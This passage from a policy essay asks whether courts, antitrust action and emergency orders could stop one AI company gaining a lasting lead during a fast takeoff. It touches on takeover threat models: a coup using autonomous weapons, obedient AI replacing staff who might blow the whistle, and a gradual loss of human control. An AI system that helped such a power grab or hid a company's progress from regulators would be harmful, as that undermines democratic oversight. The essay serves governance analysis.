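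Keeping rivals within a few months of the leader could therefore do more to prevent one company from securing a lasting lead than making courts faster. Antitrust authorities can help before takeoff begins, for example by protecting rivals' access to chips and cloud services. Rivals also need enough chips to run a takeoff of their own, and those that cannot get them may never catch up.

### A takeoff that outsiders cannot see

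Davidson told Gultasli that he considered the software feedback loop the most politically destabilising. New chip factories and data centres take months or years to build, and people living nearby notice them, whereas better algorithms can run on the machines a company already has. The company might also keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them, because using them to build better ones could put it further ahead.

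A software explosion, in which AI improves only software, is the kind of takeoff that is hardest to see. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect it to concentrate power in one country or company. They expect power to spread across many countries and industries if AI also improves chip technology and chip production.

In the one-year takeoff, the outcome is settled after 193 days. If outsiders find out after four months, about 71 days remain, just enough for an order as quick as Italy's. If they find out after seven months, even a same-day ruling would come too late. METR's independent estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic came 13 months after the speed-up began, even though Anthropic was cooperating.

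Faster courts cannot shorten this delay, so legislators would have to require companies to report their internal work. Quarterly reports would be too infrequent in the three-month takeoff, because a company could make ten years of progress between two reports. Requiring companies to notify the government within days of a specified event would work better, provided that legislators can define an event that happens early enough.

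Detection could also get harder as takeoff proceeds. Today hundreds of researchers know roughly how fast their company's models are improving, and any of them could tell a journalist or a regulator. A company that replaced its research staff with AI would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

### If adoption sets the pace

The calculation so far has treated a large enough technical lead as a settled outcome, a step that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) would question. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. For example, AI might discover a drug in a week, but clinical trials would still take years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet,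 which were transformative but not beyond human control.

On this view, a company with a five-year technical lead would still have to win customers, sign contracts and persuade officials to depend on it. Each step would take time and leave evidence for regulators. If turning the lead into lasting power took two years, S in the one-year takeoff would rise from about 6 months to 30 months. New statutes as quick as California's or New York's would then come in time, but a monopoly suit would still take twice the time available.

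Kapoor and his co-authors also doubt that takeoff is close. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Results like these can go out of date within months.

Their argument is strongest for economic power, which depends on other people buying something. It is weaker for hacking, covert persuasion and AI research, where a company only needs to change what its own staff and computers do. A coup that used an army's autonomous weapons would not have to wait for businesses to adopt AI.

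Much of the adoption could also happen before takeoff starts. Suppose a government spends five years connecting one supplier's AI to its tax, welfare and police systems. When the supplier releases a far more capable version, the government may be able to install it overnight because the contracts and connections already exist. The slow period Kapoor and his co-authors describe would be over before anyone saw a reason to go to court.

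They also want faster institutions. They say the analysis should start with how long clinical trials take, then turn to how to make drug testing faster without losing its purpose. The same approach would suit courts, especially their long periods of evidence-gathering.

### Deterrence before a ruling

A slow legal check could still change behaviour early if companies feared the eventual penalty. The IBM and Microsoft cases gave mixed evidence of this, and a fast takeoff would weaken the effect. If a company thinks there is a probability q that the outcome will be settled before any ruling, a fine of F deters it about as much as a certain fine of

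(1 − q) × F

If a company sees a 90 per cent chance that a fine will come too late to matter, a threatened fine of $10 billion has the effect of a $1 billion one, even if it is sure it would lose in court.

Employees have more to fear from breaking the law than the company does. An engineer who helps cannot be sure that the plan will succeed, or that its leaders will protect him if it does. If AI systems trained to obey did the work, the leaders would need fewer people to take that risk. Forethought gives a similar warning about coups. Criminal penalties for individuals would therefore be most useful early in takeoff, while companies still need many people's cooperation.

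### AI in courts and agencies

Davidson thinks the most promising answer is for democratic institutions to use AI themselves. In his example, two governments explain their military and political constraints to AI systems, which explore thousands of possible arms agreements and propose one within a day. The leaders still decide whether to accept it. Courts and regulators could similarly use AI to search documents, compare expert evidence and draft parts of a ruling.

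The Google search case took 62 months from complaint to final judgment, including about 35 months of pretrial work and nine months of writing the liability ruling. If AI made both stages ten times faster, they would take a little over four months instead of 44, and the whole case would take about 22. Speeding up the six months of evidence-gathering on remedies by the same factor would cut the total to about 17 months, still almost three times as long as the one-year takeoff allows.

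The rest of the time goes to steps that are harder to speed up, such as hearing witnesses and letting each side answer the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit how much AI advisers can help. They recommend building such tools now and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI.

The strongest AI models available to a court might belong to the company on trial, and a judge could hardly rely on them to assess the evidence against it. The defendant would have AI too, probably better than the court's, and could use it to file more motions, objections and expert reports. Limiting the length and number of filings might save as much time as any new software.

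### Entrenchment without a fast takeoff

A legal check can fail even when there is enough time for it. Meta won its case, and the judges in Google's two cases refused to order breakups after finding the company liable. A decade also includes at least two American presidential elections, and a new administration can drop a suit, as Reagan's did with the case against IBM. The leading company would have ten years to lobby, hire former regulators and make itself hard to replace.

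In a slow takeoff, it may also be hard to tell when the outcome has been settled. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI reaches some level of ability from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He expects people to lose that control gradually, with no single decisive moment. If so, a court could order a reasonable remedy years too late without anyone realising.

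In a slow takeoff, preventing dependence on one supplier may be more useful than speeding up lawsuits. Forethought suggests giving outsiders, including opposition parties and foreign allies, the right to audit AI systems that governments and armies use. Such audits take years to set up because few of these outsiders have the technical skills yet, but a slow takeoff would leave time to train them.

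### The danger of quick powers

A faster takeoff strengthens the argument for letting one official act immediately. Davidson told Gultasli that handing decisions to a trusted leader who can move quickly would be "an extremely dangerous path".

Faster progress makes each emergency order more powerful. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development for up to 45 days before issuing a final order. At today's pace, a company would lose about six weeks of progress to a mistaken 45-day suspension. In the one-year takeoff, it would lose about 15 months of progress and a rival that kept going could take the lead, so a Secretary might be able to choose the winner with a single order.

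Quick court review would limit the damage from an unjustified order. If a judge could cancel the order after a week, the company would lose about ten weeks of ordinary progress, even in the one-year takeoff. The judge would need technical advisers who had already studied the company's systems, which means appointing them before an emergency.
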